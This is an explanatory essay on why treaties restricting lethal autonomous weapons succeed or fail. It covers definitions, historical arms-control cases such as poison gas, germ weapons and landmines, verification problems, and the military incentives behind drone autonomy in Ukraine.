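# Why treaties on lethal autonomous weapons succeed or fail: military incentives, visible production and verification

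## What autonomous weapons are and what a treaty could restrain

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The usual term in official texts is lethal autonomous weapon system, or LAWS, while campaigners say "killer robot". Some of these weapons are decades old, such as the automatic guns that warships carry against incoming missiles. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic called for a treaty against autonomous weapons in 2012, as Blanchard and Goussac (2025) recount in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Since 2014, states have discussed them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons such as blinding lasers. Supporters of new rules fear that armies will hand decisions about killing to machines that cannot reliably tell a civilian from a soldier.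 Opponents, including Russia, answer that the laws of war already cover these weapons.

As of December 2026, no treaty on autonomous weapons exists. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the CCW's parties ended their November 2026 conference in Geneva without a mandate to negotiate one. They gave an expert group two years to draft a text and will decide its legal form later.

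### Who selects the target

An autonomous weapon differs from a remotely operated one, which is an uncrewed weapon whose human operator orders every attack over a communication link. Most armed drones of the past two decades are remotely operated. Around 40 countries had armed drones when the physicist Jürgen Altmann surveyed the problem (Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*). Some types could already take off, follow a route and land by themselves, but a person watching the video still decided what to hit. A weapon can therefore be highly automated and still count as remotely operated, as long as a person rather than the onboard computer selects the target.

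Three systems show where the line falls.

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy and many other navies mount on ships. A missile skimming the sea may leave a crew only seconds to respond, so the crew can put the gun into an automatic mode. Its radar then detects an approaching object, its computer uses the object's speed and course to judge whether it threatens the ship, and the gun fires if it does. A sailor can switch the mode off, but nobody approves individual shots. The Phalanx is an autonomous weapon by the definition above, though a limited one, since it covers a small area of sky that rarely contains anything but missiles and aircraft.

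The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition, a flying warhead that circles an area in search of a target. The legal scholar Aurel Sari describes its attack in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). The crew can launch it without knowing where any target is. It detects radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives when one matches. If the radar goes silent, the Harpy breaks off its attack. People decided beforehand that hostile radars are lawful targets, assembled the library and set how close a match has to be, but no person picked the particular radar that the Harpy destroys.

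The third system is a small attack drone with terminal guidance. A pilot flies it by video link towards a target such as an armoured vehicle, marks the vehicle on the screen, and lets onboard software steer the last stretch. The drone finishes the attack alone even if jamming then cuts the link, but it falls outside the definition because a human chose the vehicle. The same goes for a heat-seeking missile that a fighter pilot has locked onto another aircraft. Sari likewise sets apart weapons that merely deliver force against a target a person has already picked.

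In early September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines these weapons in roughly this way, as AFP reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Shortly before the expert group adopted the text, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, read out the group's understanding of the wording, according to a UN transcript. On that understanding, a system counts as autonomous if the people planning an attack name only a category of target and the system works out which objects in that category to strike, so the definition covers the Harpy. The case is different if the planners have themselves determined a specific group of targets, such as one particular enemy formation.

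This distinction is less clear than it looks, though. Suppose the drone with terminal guidance loses sight of the vehicle its pilot chose when it passes behind a wall, and the software then locks onto and hits another vehicle of the same type. Sari's article describes a real weapon that comes close to this, the SPICE-250, a guided bomb whose recognition software learns what certain types of target look like before a strike. The user sets a policy in advance that determines whether the bomb may go on to a secondary target.

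There is also disagreement over which functions a weapon must perform alone to count as autonomous. The expert group's December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target". The group had dropped "identify" that May and then put it back. If a weapon must do all three alone, an army could give a human a token part in identifying targets and claim that the weapon is not autonomous. Sari would keep only "select" and "engage", and read "select" broadly enough to include identification. The simpler wording used here does the same, and is close to that of a bill before the US Congress, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which covers weapons that can select and engage targets "once activated".

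This definition does not include artificial intelligence. Journalists and researchers often add it. Blanchard's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* describes them as weapons that use AI to identify and attack targets. Most new autonomous weapons do use AI, but matching a radar signal against a library doesn't require machine learning. A treaty on "AI weapons" might well leave out the Harpy while covering plenty of logistics software.

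### One airframe, two kinds of weapon

The small attack drone described above has motors, a camera, a processor good enough to follow a moving object, and a warhead. In that version, the tracking routine starts when a pilot marks something on a screen. A different routine could compare everything in the camera's view with stored images of armoured vehicles and start the dive once a match passes some threshold. Loading that routine would turn the drone into an autonomous weapon without any change to the airframe. Altmann writes that the same physical systems could work in both roles, with only the control software differing. A photograph can show whether a drone carries a bomb but not whether a person or software orders its release, which makes software a serious obstacle to inspection.

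According to the chair's September statement, the agreed text defines these weapons by what they can do, regardless of what their designers intended, and the group considered but did not adopt wording about purpose and primary function. A capability test stops a state from excusing a weapon by saying that its autonomous mode is only a back-up. But a software update can change a drone's capability overnight, so a state could truthfully report a fleet of remotely operated weapons and have a fleet of autonomous ones the next day.

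Autonomous weapons would be easier to ban if none existed yet. Altmann argued in 2024 that, point defence aside, weapons that search a region for targets "do not yet exist", apart from possible early models in Libya and Ukraine, so states could still ban them before armies came to depend on them. The Harpy seems to contradict this, because it searches a region for radars to attack and has been on the market since the 1990s. The claim is more defensible if limited to weapons that find vehicles or people by camera, which are newer and harder to build because their targets don't have to transmit a signal as a radar does. But by June 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that watches over the laws of war, was describing autonomous weapons as already in use and spreading fast in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*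 (2026), so a treaty would now have to restrain weapons that armed forces already own.

A treaty would not have to restrain every autonomous weapon. The ICRC wants to forbid the worst kinds and limit the rest, and Altmann's proposed ban exempts guns like the Phalanx. Classifying a weapon as autonomous does not settle whether a treaty should forbid it.

### Four points at which arms control can act

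Arms control means any agreement or mutual restraint that limits the development, production, possession or use of a weapon. It includes binding treaties, non-binding declarations, customs that become law, and tacit understandings between enemies. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) identifies four points in the life of a weapon at which states can intervene.

States can try to restrict access to a technology by keeping the know-how and materials from spreading. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let inspectors monitor their nuclear material. For autonomous weapons, states would have to control chips, sensors or target-recognition software, nearly all of which have civilian uses. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible for this reason,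 but that bans on particular uses may be feasible.

A treaty can ban the production and possession of a weapon without restricting the underlying technology. Members of the 1997 Anti-Personnel Mines Convention agree to destroy their stocks of these mines and make no more. Such a ban is harder to apply to autonomous weapons because a banned weapon and a permitted one may share an airframe and come off the same assembly line.

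States can allow a weapon and cap how many each side has. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five naval powers limited the total tonnage of their battleships. Nobody can tell autonomous drones from remotely operated ones by looking at them, so a workable cap would probably have to count armed drones of both kinds.

A treaty can let states keep a weapon but restrict how they use it in war. The London Protocol of 1936 required a submarine to get a merchant ship's crew and passengers to safety before sinking the ship. Altmann's central proposal is a rule of this kind, requiring a responsible, accountable human to control every attack. The ICRC suggests limiting the types of target an autonomous weapon may attack, and the area and length of time in which it may operate.

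A rule about use requires the least of armies in peacetime, so they may accept it more readily. But it leaves the weapon in the arsenal, so the breakout time, the time a state needs to get from compliance to a usable forbidden capability, is close to zero. Controls on technology or production give longer warning, but they intrude much further into a country's industry. For a technology as common as image recognition, that intrusion could be enormous.

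### Compliance, verification and enforcement

Compliance, verification and enforcement are different things, though arguments about treaties often confuse them. A state complies when its forces keep to its obligations under the treaty. Verification is gathering and judging information to decide whether a party is complying. Enforcement is what the other parties do once they conclude that it isn't, which can range from protesting to building the same weapon themselves. A driver who stays under the speed limit on an empty road complies even if there is no camera to verify it and no police officer to enforce it.

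People who call a ban on autonomous weapons "unenforceable" may mean that nobody could detect a breach, or that everybody would know about a breach and nobody would act. Better records of attacks would help only with the first problem.

Verification matters even among states that intend to comply. Altmann argues that a party that secretly kept the weapon could inflict a fatal defeat on one that gave it up, so even an honest government has a motive to hide a few of its own. Its rival can reason the same way, and fear can then destroy a treaty that both sides wanted. Reliable information about each other's weapons prevents this. Inspectors can provide it, but Scharre and Lamberth point out that states sometimes rely on their own intelligence services. Treaties call the technical side of this work "national technical means," which covers satellites and similar ways of watching a rival without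 its cooperation.

A treaty can also be enforced without a court or the UN Security Council. Scharre and Lamberth read the historical record as showing that fear of enemy reprisal restrains armed forces in wartime, while international disapproval does not. This is usually called reciprocity, meaning that restraint lasts because each side expects the other to answer a breach in kind.

### What counts as success

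Scharre and Lamberth judge an arms control agreement successful when it restrains what states do. They apply this test to a weapon's development, the quantity produced, its deployment and its use. Blanchard and Goussac draw a similar distinction between outputs, such as treaties and declarations, and outcomes, such as a government not using a certain type of weapon.

A state's signature on a treaty is a poor guide to whether the treaty will restrain it. Germany accepted the submarine rules of 1936, but one of its submarines sank a passenger liner without warning on the day Britain declared war in 1939. The United States was bound by the same rules and ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. States also sometimes follow treaties they have not ratified. The US Senate refused in 1999 to approve the treaty banning all nuclear tests, partly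 over doubts about verification, but the United States conducted no nuclear test explosions in the following two decades.

By this standard, success comes in degrees. Scharre and Lamberth count the modern ban on chemical weapons among the most successful agreements, even though states have broken it. The Washington treaty lapsed at the end of 1936, after Japan withdrew, but for some fourteen years it limited the most expensive part of a naval arms race. Later failures do not undo the benefit to people these agreements spared from being killed or from paying for more ships. Blanchard argues that even non-binding guidance on autonomous weapons can influence behaviour and prepare the ground for law, but some of the policymakers he and Goussac interviewed worry that a modest deal now would use up the chance of a serious one later. Partial restraint is also dangerous if one side disarms while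 the other only appears to.

There is a further difficulty in giving a treaty credit for restraint. The ICRC cites the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which states agreed before such lasers came into wide use, as proof that early bans work. Armies have indeed not blinded each other with lasers on any scale. How much of that is the protocol's doing depends on how badly they wanted to, and so anyone drafting a treaty on autonomous weapons, or judging one, has to start with what soldiers want. The questions come in roughly this order:

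1. When have armed forces been willing to give up a weapon, and what did it cost them?
2. What do they gain from autonomous weapons, and what do they fear from them?
3. What exactly should a treaty forbid?
4. Which stage of production can outsiders see?
5. How can anyone check compliance, before an attack and after it?
6. Without an outside inspector, does keeping the rule still pay?
7. Which states have to join, and in what forum could they agree?
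8. What should the others do when a party cheats or walks out?

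## When armed forces have reason to give up a weapon: gas, germs and landmines

Armed forces give up a weapon most readily when they lose little by doing so. Scharre and Lamberth, who compared attempts at arms control from antiquity to the present, call military value the most important influence on whether states want to restrain a weapon. A weapon's military value is how much it adds to an armed force's ability to win, compared with the other means available. A weapon can kill many people and still have little military value if artillery does the same job more reliably, or if the enemy can reply in kind and cancel the advantage.

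Soldiers and lawyers have long believed that states are unlikely to give up useful weapons. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, quotes the American naval officer Alfred Mahan, who remarked at the Hague peace conference of 1899 that people had always called new weapons barbarous and that armies had adopted them anyway. Crootof (2015) quotes a 1928 book by M.W. Royse on what the Hague delegates prohibited. They kept high-explosive shells, mines and torpedoes but condemned expanding bullets, which Royse thought inefficient, and bombing from balloons, which he thought useless. Royse held that the more efficient a weapon is, the less likely states are to restrict it.

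### What predicts whether a ban holds

Watts reviewed efforts to regulate weapons from poison and the crossbow to nuclear bombs, and found six properties that make states more or less willing to accept limits. Crootof looked for what successful bans have in common and listed eight traits. Scharre and Lamberth built on both lists and sorted their own factors into two groups, desirability and feasibility. Desirability is whether states want the restraint, which depends on a weapon's military value weighed against how horrible they think it is. Feasibility is whether they can make the restraint work.

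| | Watts | Crootof | Scharre and Lamberth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness in war | Effectiveness | Ineffectiveness; other means of doing the same job | Military value |
| Harm | Whether military hospitals can treat the wounds | Unnecessary suffering; indiscriminate effects | Cruel or indiscriminate effects |
| Balance of power | Disruptiveness | – | Threat to stability or the social order |
| Stage of adoption | Novelty; extent of deployment | – | – |
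| Public opinion | Notoriety | Public concern and campaigning | – |
| The rule itself | – | Clear, narrow wording; earlier rules on similar weapons | Clarity; earlier rules on similar weapons |
| Participation | – | Commitment of enough states | Number of states the agreement needs |
| Keeping the rule | – | – | Ability to comply; ability to verify |

By effectiveness Watts means both access, or reaching enemies whom other weapons can't reach, and dominance, or the power to decide a battle or a war. States readily banned weapons whose fragments don't show up on an X-ray, because hospital surgeons have to search for the fragments by hand. Deployment is how far armies have already bought a weapon and built it into their operations. States rarely ban a widely deployed weapon quickly, though they sometimes accept rules on how to use it.

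The three works disagree about how much a weapon's usefulness matters. Scharre and Lamberth write that Watts and Crootof agree that effectiveness is arguably the most important factor. Watts says roughly that, hedged with "may be", but Crootof doesn't. Crootof's article gives its eight traits no weights and names states' commitment as the best indicator of success. As a forecast this is close to circular, since a government's commitment depends largely on what it would have to give up. But Crootof also observes that most failed bans covered weapons that were extremely effective and that nothing else could replace at the time. The three works therefore broadly agree about which bans to expect.

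Watts and Scharre and Lamberth disagree more sharply about weapons that could upset the existing order. Watts treats this power as a strong sign that a ban will fail, because the powerful try to outlaw such weapons and everyone else adopts them. A church council condemned the crossbow in 1139, when a commoner with little training could use one to kill an armoured knight, but within decades it was in use across Europe. Britain repeatedly tried and failed to outlaw the submarine, which threatened its command of the sea. Scharre and Lamberth count disruptiveness as a reason for arms control, and cite American and Soviet agreements such as the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. They and Watts can both be right, depending on whom the weapon would upset. The crossbow threatened knights but helped almost everyone else, while missile defences worried both superpowers and hardly anyone else could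 have built them.

They also disagree about cruelty. Watts thinks that wounds which defeat ordinary medical treatment predict a ban fairly well. Crootof points out that campaigners have accused nearly every weapon of causing unnecessary suffering, so the accusation does little to make a ban more likely. Scharre and Lamberth find that cruelty matters mostly when a weapon has little military value anyway. Their example is the German sawback bayonet of the First World War, whose serrated edge, meant for cutting wood, reportedly made terrible wounds. Germany withdrew it after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing any German they caught with one, and its soldiers lost little by going back to a plain blade.

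None of these studies includes a statistical test, and the cases are few. Crootof draws eight traits from nine kinds of weapon or warfare, so some of the traits could easily be coincidental. It is also easy to decide, once armies have given up a weapon, that they never needed it. Better evidence of a weapon's usefulness comes from what soldiers did with it and said about it while they still had it.

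### Poison gas in the First World War

The first experiments with gas achieved nothing. Scharre and Lamberth recount that French troops threw tear-gas grenades in August 1914, but the gas thinned out in the open air. In October, German gunners fired 3,000 shells of a chemical irritant at British troops at Neuve-Chapelle, with no effect. In January 1915, they fired 18,000 tear-gas shells at Russian positions at Bolimów, where the cold turned the gas to liquid.

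The first effective gas attack took place near Ypres in Belgium on 22 April 1915. German troops opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand and let a breeze carry the cloud towards the enemy trenches. The gas killed or injured about 6,000 French soldiers, and many others fled. It also killed or injured many of the Germans who opened the canisters. The attack opened a gap in the Allied line, but German infantry hesitated to walk into their own gas and missed the chance to exploit it.

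Five months later the British tried the same thing at Loos, in northern France. They planned to use 5,100 cylinders holding 140 tons of chlorine, enough to overwhelm the primitive German masks of the time, according to *The Battle of Loos, 1915*. Engineers released the gas an hour before the infantry went forward. In some places the wind blew it back into the British trenches, and in others it hung between the lines. The National Army Museum's *Battle of Loos* quotes a lieutenant who could see no more than ten yards and could not find the landmarks meant to guide him. The gas injured 2,632 British soldiers, about one in twenty of the army's more than 50,000 casualties at Loos, and seven of them died. Even so, the infantry broke into the German positions on the first day, but it later lost the ground because it lacked reinforcements and supplies.

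Danger to the user can't fully explain why armies later gave up gas, because they largely solved that problem during the war. Both sides moved to shells and mortar bombs, which released the gas far from their own trenches and depended less on the wind.

Masks were a more lasting problem, because a soldier wearing one sees less, struggles for breath and shoots less accurately. One of the main reasons to use gas was to force the enemy into masks, which slowed troops down even when the gas injured nobody. But an army that gassed ground it wanted to capture had to send its own men across in masks too. Mustard gas could contaminate a position for days, so it was more useful for keeping the enemy out of a place than for capturing it.

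Writers still disagree about how useful gas was overall. Scharre and Lamberth report that armies fired 66 million gas shells and that gas killed about 90,000 people, less than one per cent of the war's 17 million dead. They conclude that it had little effect on the outcome. The historian Tim Cook objects to dismissing gas as unimportant after Ypres. It caused over a million casualties, and armies kept developing deadlier mixtures and better ways to deliver them until 1918. *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons* likewise states that gas never broke the stalemate but played a part in practically every large battle. The foreword to Heller's *Chemical Warfare in World War 1* (1984), a US Army history, goes further and claims that gas almost changed the war's outcome.

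That last claim is hard to reconcile with the death toll, but Cook is partly right. Commanders would not have kept firing millions of rounds of gas if they had thought it useless. Gas helped in particular battles but gave neither side a lasting advantage, because both had masks and gas.

Scharre and Lamberth argue that the 1899 declaration against gas shells failed partly because nobody in 1915 yet knew how useful gas would be. Both sides had expected a short war and were desperate to break the deadlock in the trenches, and Germany feared that France would field gas first. American newspapers had wrongly reported that the French had a poison-gas shell. By 1939 the major armies knew roughly what gas could and couldn't do, which is partly why they kept it in storage during the Second World War. If this is right, uncertainty about a weapon's value can be as bad for a ban as high value, because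 generals don't want to give up a weapon that might win the war.

### Biological weapons and the American renunciation of 1969

Germs are even harder to use in battle. Watts writes that chemical and biological agents used against troops in fortifications linger, cost a lot, take time to work and, most importantly, can blow back on friendly forces. The delay is a particular problem with disease, because a soldier who inhales anthrax spores can keep fighting that day and probably the next. The spores therefore don't help a commander who needs a trench cleared before an assault.

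A contagious disease can also cross the front line in either direction. Japan's army spread cholera and other diseases in China during a campaign in 1942, and by some accounts infected large numbers of its own soldiers when they advanced into the area. Anthrax doesn't normally pass from person to person, but its spores survive in soil for decades. British scientists tested it on the Scottish island of Gruinard during the Second World War, and the government did not declare the island safe until 1990. Producing anthrax also endangers people living nearby. In 1979 it escaped from a Soviet military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people there.

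In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States and ordered its stocks destroyed. Crootof, following an earlier article by the lawyer Bonnie Docherty, reports that the United States did so after concluding that the weapons had limited military effectiveness. That is plausible for battlefield use but less obviously true of attacks on whole cities or regions, since American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that aircraft could spread infectious agents across very large areas.

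The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson pressed another argument on Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. It held even if biological weapons were effective. Few countries could afford the reactors or enrichment plants needed to build nuclear weapons, but biological weapons required competent microbiologists and equipment similar to a brewery's. If the United States went on perfecting them, it would show poorer countries how to kill on a huge scale at low cost and make it seem normal to try. As the leader in expensive weapons, the United States had the most to lose if mass killing became cheap, so it should want every country, itself included, to give up biological weapons.

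On this reasoning, the better the weapon works, the stronger a powerful state's case for getting rid of it. This is quite different from the claim that armies give up only useless weapons.

One country's renunciation doesn't stop others from building the weapon. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention while secretly building up its own programme. But the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, so it had less to lose from being cheated than a country with no other deterrent. Crootof's trait of having other means available explains much of why the United States could accept that risk.

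Most of the 171 states that had joined the Biological Weapons Convention by 2015 were not powerful, even though germ weapons might have helped them against stronger states. One likely reason is that a weak state's most probable enemy is a neighbour of about the same strength, which can afford germ weapons too. Some weak states did not want to agree to a ban. Iraq, for example, was pursuing biological weapons before it joined the convention, and other states condemned it almost unanimously when this became known.

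### Landmines

An anti-personnel mine goes off when somebody steps on it or touches it. Armies have used mines since the American Civil War as a cheap way to hold ground without putting soldiers on it. But mines also go off under soldiers of the army that laid them. An army that lays a minefield in retreat may have to cross it when it advances, and by then the maps may be lost or the mines may have shifted in mud and floodwater. The enemy can also dig up the mines and lay them elsewhere.

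In Korea, some American troops died in minefields that their own side had laid. In Vietnam, mines and booby traps caused a much larger share of American casualties than in Korea, and the enemy had salvaged much of the explosive from American munitions. Campaigners against mines could therefore point to a wealthy modern army with long experience of being harmed by the weapon, which opponents of poison gas could never quite do.

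Campaigners against landmines argued that the weapon had little military value. In 1996 the Red Cross published *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?*, a study of how useful the mines had been to armies in past wars. It concluded that their usefulness was limited and did not justify the harm to civilians. Watts cites the study as a sign that campaigners had learned to argue on military grounds. Retired commanders joined the campaign, among them Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. According to Erickson's *Changing History?*, retired officers argued that the mines were unreliable and had little strategic value, so nobody needed to invent a safer version.

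This evidence deserves somewhat less weight because the Red Cross wanted a ban and retired officers no longer have to defend a border. The serving American military disagreed with them. It still saw value in mines, particularly in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea, and the United States argued that "smart" mines which switch themselves off would spare civilians. When other governments refused its request for exceptions, the United States stayed out of the 1997 treaty, as did Russia and China, which also relied on mines. Many of the 122 countries that signed that December had never relied heavily on them. This pattern largely fits the military-value theory.

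Members also had to give up only some of their mines. The treaty allows mines against vehicles and charges that a watching soldier sets off by hand, so an army could still defend a position with explosives.

Human Rights Watch's *The Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots* (2017) offers a serious rival explanation, describing civil society as the driving force behind the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. Erickson points out that governments discussed banning anti-personnel mines in the 1970s without success, but agreed on a ban in the 1990s within about five years of the campaign's launch, even though the mine itself had hardly changed. Any theory based on usefulness has to explain that timing. Erickson argues that the end of the Cold War left it unclear who would lead and what the main threat was, which gave smaller states and campaigners room to act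 without the superpowers' consent.

Both explanations probably hold. The end of the Cold War also made a mass invasion of western Europe much less likely, which reduced the need to hold long borders cheaply and so made mines less valuable. Erickson concedes that mines' low strategic value helps explain why the large states that opposed the treaty didn't try harder to stop it. Human Rights Watch helped to run these campaigns, so it has reason to rate their influence highly. Campaigners have worked against nuclear weapons for far longer, with support from scientists, churches and unions, but no nuclear-armed state has yet accepted a ban.

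### Why states keep nuclear weapons

States do not give up weapons simply because they are horrific, or they would have given up nuclear weapons first. Crootof reports that the bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed more than 140,000 people within a few months, and that the one dropped on Nagasaki killed about 74,000 by the end of 1945. Together, the two bombs killed more than twice as many people as all the gas used in the First World War. They burned and irradiated both soldiers and civilians, and a large enough nuclear exchange could kill a substantial part of humanity.

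Governments have nevertheless been careful to keep nuclear weapons legal. When Britain and France later joined the 1977 protocol updating the laws of war, they stated that they understood its rules not to cover nuclear weapons. Watts notes that allies with none of their own, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, said much the same because they relied on other countries' bombs for protection. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using nuclear weapons would generally break the law, but it could not say whether this held when a state's survival was at stake. A treaty banning them has been in force since 2021, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it.

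Scharre and Lamberth attribute this to the weapons' value, because nuclear weapons are uniquely effective and gas is not. The effectiveness of nuclear weapons is partly a matter of belief. Strategists have argued for decades over whether anybody could win a nuclear war, and Watts calls the bomb's capacity to win a war today highly debatable. This matters little because governments value the bomb for deterring attacks, and they can't think of anything else that would do so as well. A ban on nuclear weapons would need to offer them some other way of feeling safe.

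Governments that value nuclear weapons highly have still accepted limits on their number, on testing and on their spread to other countries, but under all of these limits they kept the weapons.

### Do states ban only useless weapons?

Taken literally, the claim is false. Armies found gas useful enough to fire it throughout 1918, and Scharre and Lamberth observe that if military value were all that mattered, far more states would use gas today, if only to make enemy troops wear masks. Crootof makes the same objection and adds landmines as another possible exception.

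Watts points out that flamethrowers and other incendiary weapons, like gas, can reach soldiers sheltering in bunkers and tunnels. They cause dreadful suffering, and people have campaigned hard against them. But flame works at once, and an attacker can aim it with much less risk of its drifting back. States banned gas entirely, but for incendiaries they accepted only limits on use near civilians. Since the two are about equally cruel, reliability and the availability of substitutes explain the difference better than cruelty does. An army that gave up gas still had fire and high explosives for the same job.

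So the more defensible claim is that states ban weapons they can do without. These include weapons that don't work, as well as working weapons that hurt the user's own troops, can be replaced by something else, or lose their benefit once the enemy has them too. Meselson's argument about biological weapons adds effective weapons that a strong state would rather nobody had.

The value of gas also depends heavily on the target. Egypt used it in Yemen in the 1960s, Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, and Bashar al-Assad's forces used it in Syria, often against people who had no masks and no gas of their own. Against them it was still effective and fairly safe to use. If military value were all that mattered, we would expect more such attacks than there have been. Trabucco, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen's Centre for Military Studies, credits the strength of the chemical weapons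 ban to robust institutions and an international taboo. Both may well restrain governments that could otherwise gas defenceless people. But the institutions and much of the taboo came after the major armies had lost interest in gas, and it is hard to imagine the United States or the Soviet Union agreeing to inspections of a weapon they thought might win a war.

A weapon's military value can also rise again, so that states give up much more by keeping a ban than they did when they accepted it. In 1899 states agreed not to drop bombs from balloons for five years. When they renewed the promise in 1907, aeroplanes were flying, and France, Japan and Russia declined to ratify the renewal. The declaration remained formally in force but had no noticeable effect on the bombing of cities.

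Two early cases in Scharre and Lamberth show how much a country's willingness to restrict guns depends on its enemies. In 1523 Henry VIII of England forbade anyone with an income below 100 pounds a year to own a gun. Twenty years later he went to war with France and allowed every male aged 16 or over to own one. Japan restricted guns for some 250 years. Its armies had carried tens of thousands of them into Korea in the 1590s, but after 1603 a single government controlled the country and faced no serious threat from abroad. It brought the gunsmiths together in one town and paid them whether they made guns or not. By the later 1600s and 1700s it was ordering no more than about 300 small guns every other year, for a warrior class of half a million. In 1853 American warships arrived with cannon far heavier than anything on the Japanese coast. The government fell in 1867, and its successor had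 built a modern army by the end of the century.

Something similar has happened with landmines. In 2014 the United States announced that it would stop producing or acquiring the mines the treaty forbids. Later administrations dropped and restored that policy, and in 2024 the United States sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine to slow Russian infantry. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which had joined the treaty when a Russian invasion seemed unlikely, have since left it. The retired commanders of 1996 may have been right about the wars they had fought, but a country with a long land border and a hostile neighbour is planning for a different kind of war.

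## What armed forces gain and fear from autonomous weapons

In Ukraine, drones fly roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. *Defining Autonomy* bases its case for autonomy partly on that figure. But human pilots direct most of those drones, so the figure mainly shows how much armies need drones of any kind. A weapon's military value depends on what else could do the job, and for most autonomous weapons the obvious alternative is a remotely operated one.

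The argument that machines should take risks instead of soldiers applies to remotely operated weapons as well as autonomous ones. After an American F-15E was lost over Iran in April 2026, the search for its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of people, according to CSIS researchers. Either a remotely operated or an autonomous aircraft would have made that rescue unnecessary, because neither would have had a crew on board.

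### Reacting faster than a crew can

Speed matters most in defence against missiles. A ship's radar mounted 20 metres above the water can't detect a missile flying 5 metres above the water until it comes over the horizon, about 27 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile arrives a minute and a half later. One flying three times as fast arrives in half a minute. If eight of the faster missiles come at once, a crew that approves every shot has less than four seconds per missile, and the interceptors need part of that half minute to reach their targets. No remotely operated weapon does this job as well, so navies are very unlikely to give up guns like the Phalanx.

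Speed is usually worth less in attack than in defence. If a pilot takes ten seconds to decide whether a vehicle is a tank, the drone will normally still hit it. Exceptions include attacking a missile launcher that drives out of hiding, fires and disappears again, or using a drone to catch another drone.

### Attacking after jamming cuts the link

A remotely operated drone sends video to its pilot and receives commands by radio. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise on the same frequencies. The link tends to fail near the target, when the pilot most needs it, because the drone is then low, far from its pilot and close to the enemy's jammers. Armies have found several ways around this problem, only one of which makes the drone an autonomous weapon.

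| Way round jamming | Who selects the target | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone | The pilot | The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag |
| Terminal guidance | The pilot, before the last stretch | The link has to hold until the pilot sees the target |
| Target selection on board | Software | It may pick the wrong object when nobody can call it back |

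Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, reported in 2025 that onboard guidance raised the share of Ukrainian attack drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. At those rates an army needs one or two drones for each hit instead of five to ten. The numbers come from wartime reporting rather than a controlled trial, so they may well overstate the improvement. Most of the improvement comes from terminal guidance, which an army could keep under a ban on autonomous weapons.

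Software that selects targets offers a further advantage when the link fails before anyone has seen the target, because the weapon can still find and attack one. For example, an army might want to attack supply trucks far behind the front, where its cables don't reach and radio signals are unreliable. Blanchard counts this reach among the main military attractions of autonomous weapons. The advantage is real but narrower than one might infer from the hit rates.

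### One soldier and many weapons

CSIS researchers estimate that a single strike by a first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its camera, takes three to six people. Besides the pilot, somebody monitors the sensors and jamming, an engineer prepares the explosive, and a commander decides whether to attack. A hundred simultaneous strikes would therefore take 300 to 600 soldiers. To a country running out of soldiers, autonomy looks like a way to carry out more attacks with the same number of people.

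Autonomy would not remove all the work of operating drones, since somebody still has to arm them and carry them forward. Armed forces could also get much of the saving without letting software choose targets. If the drones flew and searched by themselves and sent back pictures of possible targets, one person spending ten seconds on each picture could approve or reject 360 an hour. But this requires a working communications link, and a person who is tired by the three-hundredth picture may approve whatever the software proposes.

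Attacks on fixed targets need even less autonomy. Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in October 2025, compared with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. Most drones of this type fly to coordinates that people entered beforehand, which works for targets that don't move, such as power stations. Onboard target selection helps mainly against moving targets.

### How much of the war in Ukraine is autonomous

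Neither the Russian nor the Ukrainian army publishes how often software picks the target, and experts disagree. The CSIS researchers write that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", but later in the same paper they say Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Blanchard says autonomous weapons cause casualties there every day.

This disagreement is partly about definitions. The CSIS researchers describe a drone as having end-to-end autonomy if it receives a goal, plans its route, navigates without GPS, finds the target and chooses how to strike it. A weapon can fall well short of that and still select and attack targets by itself, as the Harpy does.

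In 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence examined downed examples of the V2U, a small Russian attack drone. It reported that the drone navigates by comparing its camera picture with stored images of the ground, and searches for targets on its own. If that description is accurate, the V2U is an autonomous weapon. Russia has released no figures on how often it hits the right target.

Software that helps a pilot is much more common than software that replaces one. Automatic target recognition and navigation aids are already routine in Ukraine, according to the CSIS paper. In July 2025 the company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. At 200,000 a month, the kits would equip about five days' worth of drones.

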